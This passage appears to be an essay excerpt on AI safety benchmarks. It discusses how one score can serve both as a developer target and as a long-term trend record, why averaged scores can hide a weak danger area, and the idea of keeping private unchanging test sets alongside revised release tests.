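A single safety score can meet both standards for a while if it covers one well-defined danger. For example, a private set of requests for help with biological weapons, with a fixed scoring rule and no reward for good scores, could show whether models had become less willing to help over a year or two. Hardly anyone would dispute the goal, and developers would have little chance to train on the requests.

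Over a longer period, or for safety in general, the two standards conflict when applied to a single score. A score that companies aim at has to be revised as models learn the test and new dangers appear, or it stops representing the goal. But each revision interrupts the record. The 2025 revision of the transparency index was probably right, but it made the index's scores much less comparable over time.

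Averaging can also hide a serious weakness when developers decide whether to release a model. A model that scores 90 on four dangers and 40 on a fifth averages 80. Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes approving a system only if each of five scores reaches a minimum, so this model would fail if the minimum were 60. This is one engineer's proposal and is not in force, and its dimensions, such as "alignment", would be very hard to measure. But separate minimums suit serious risks better than an average, because politeness or good record-keeping can't make up for helping to build a weapon.

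Developers will aim at minimum scores too, so a set of scores can serve as targets and also record change only if some of the scores bring developers no reward. Evaluators could revise the release tests as often as the dangers require and keep a smaller private set unchanged to record the trend. When the private set stops being useful, they could link its scores to those of a new set before retiring it. This costs more than a single benchmark, and companies would have to accept being measured by tests they can't see.
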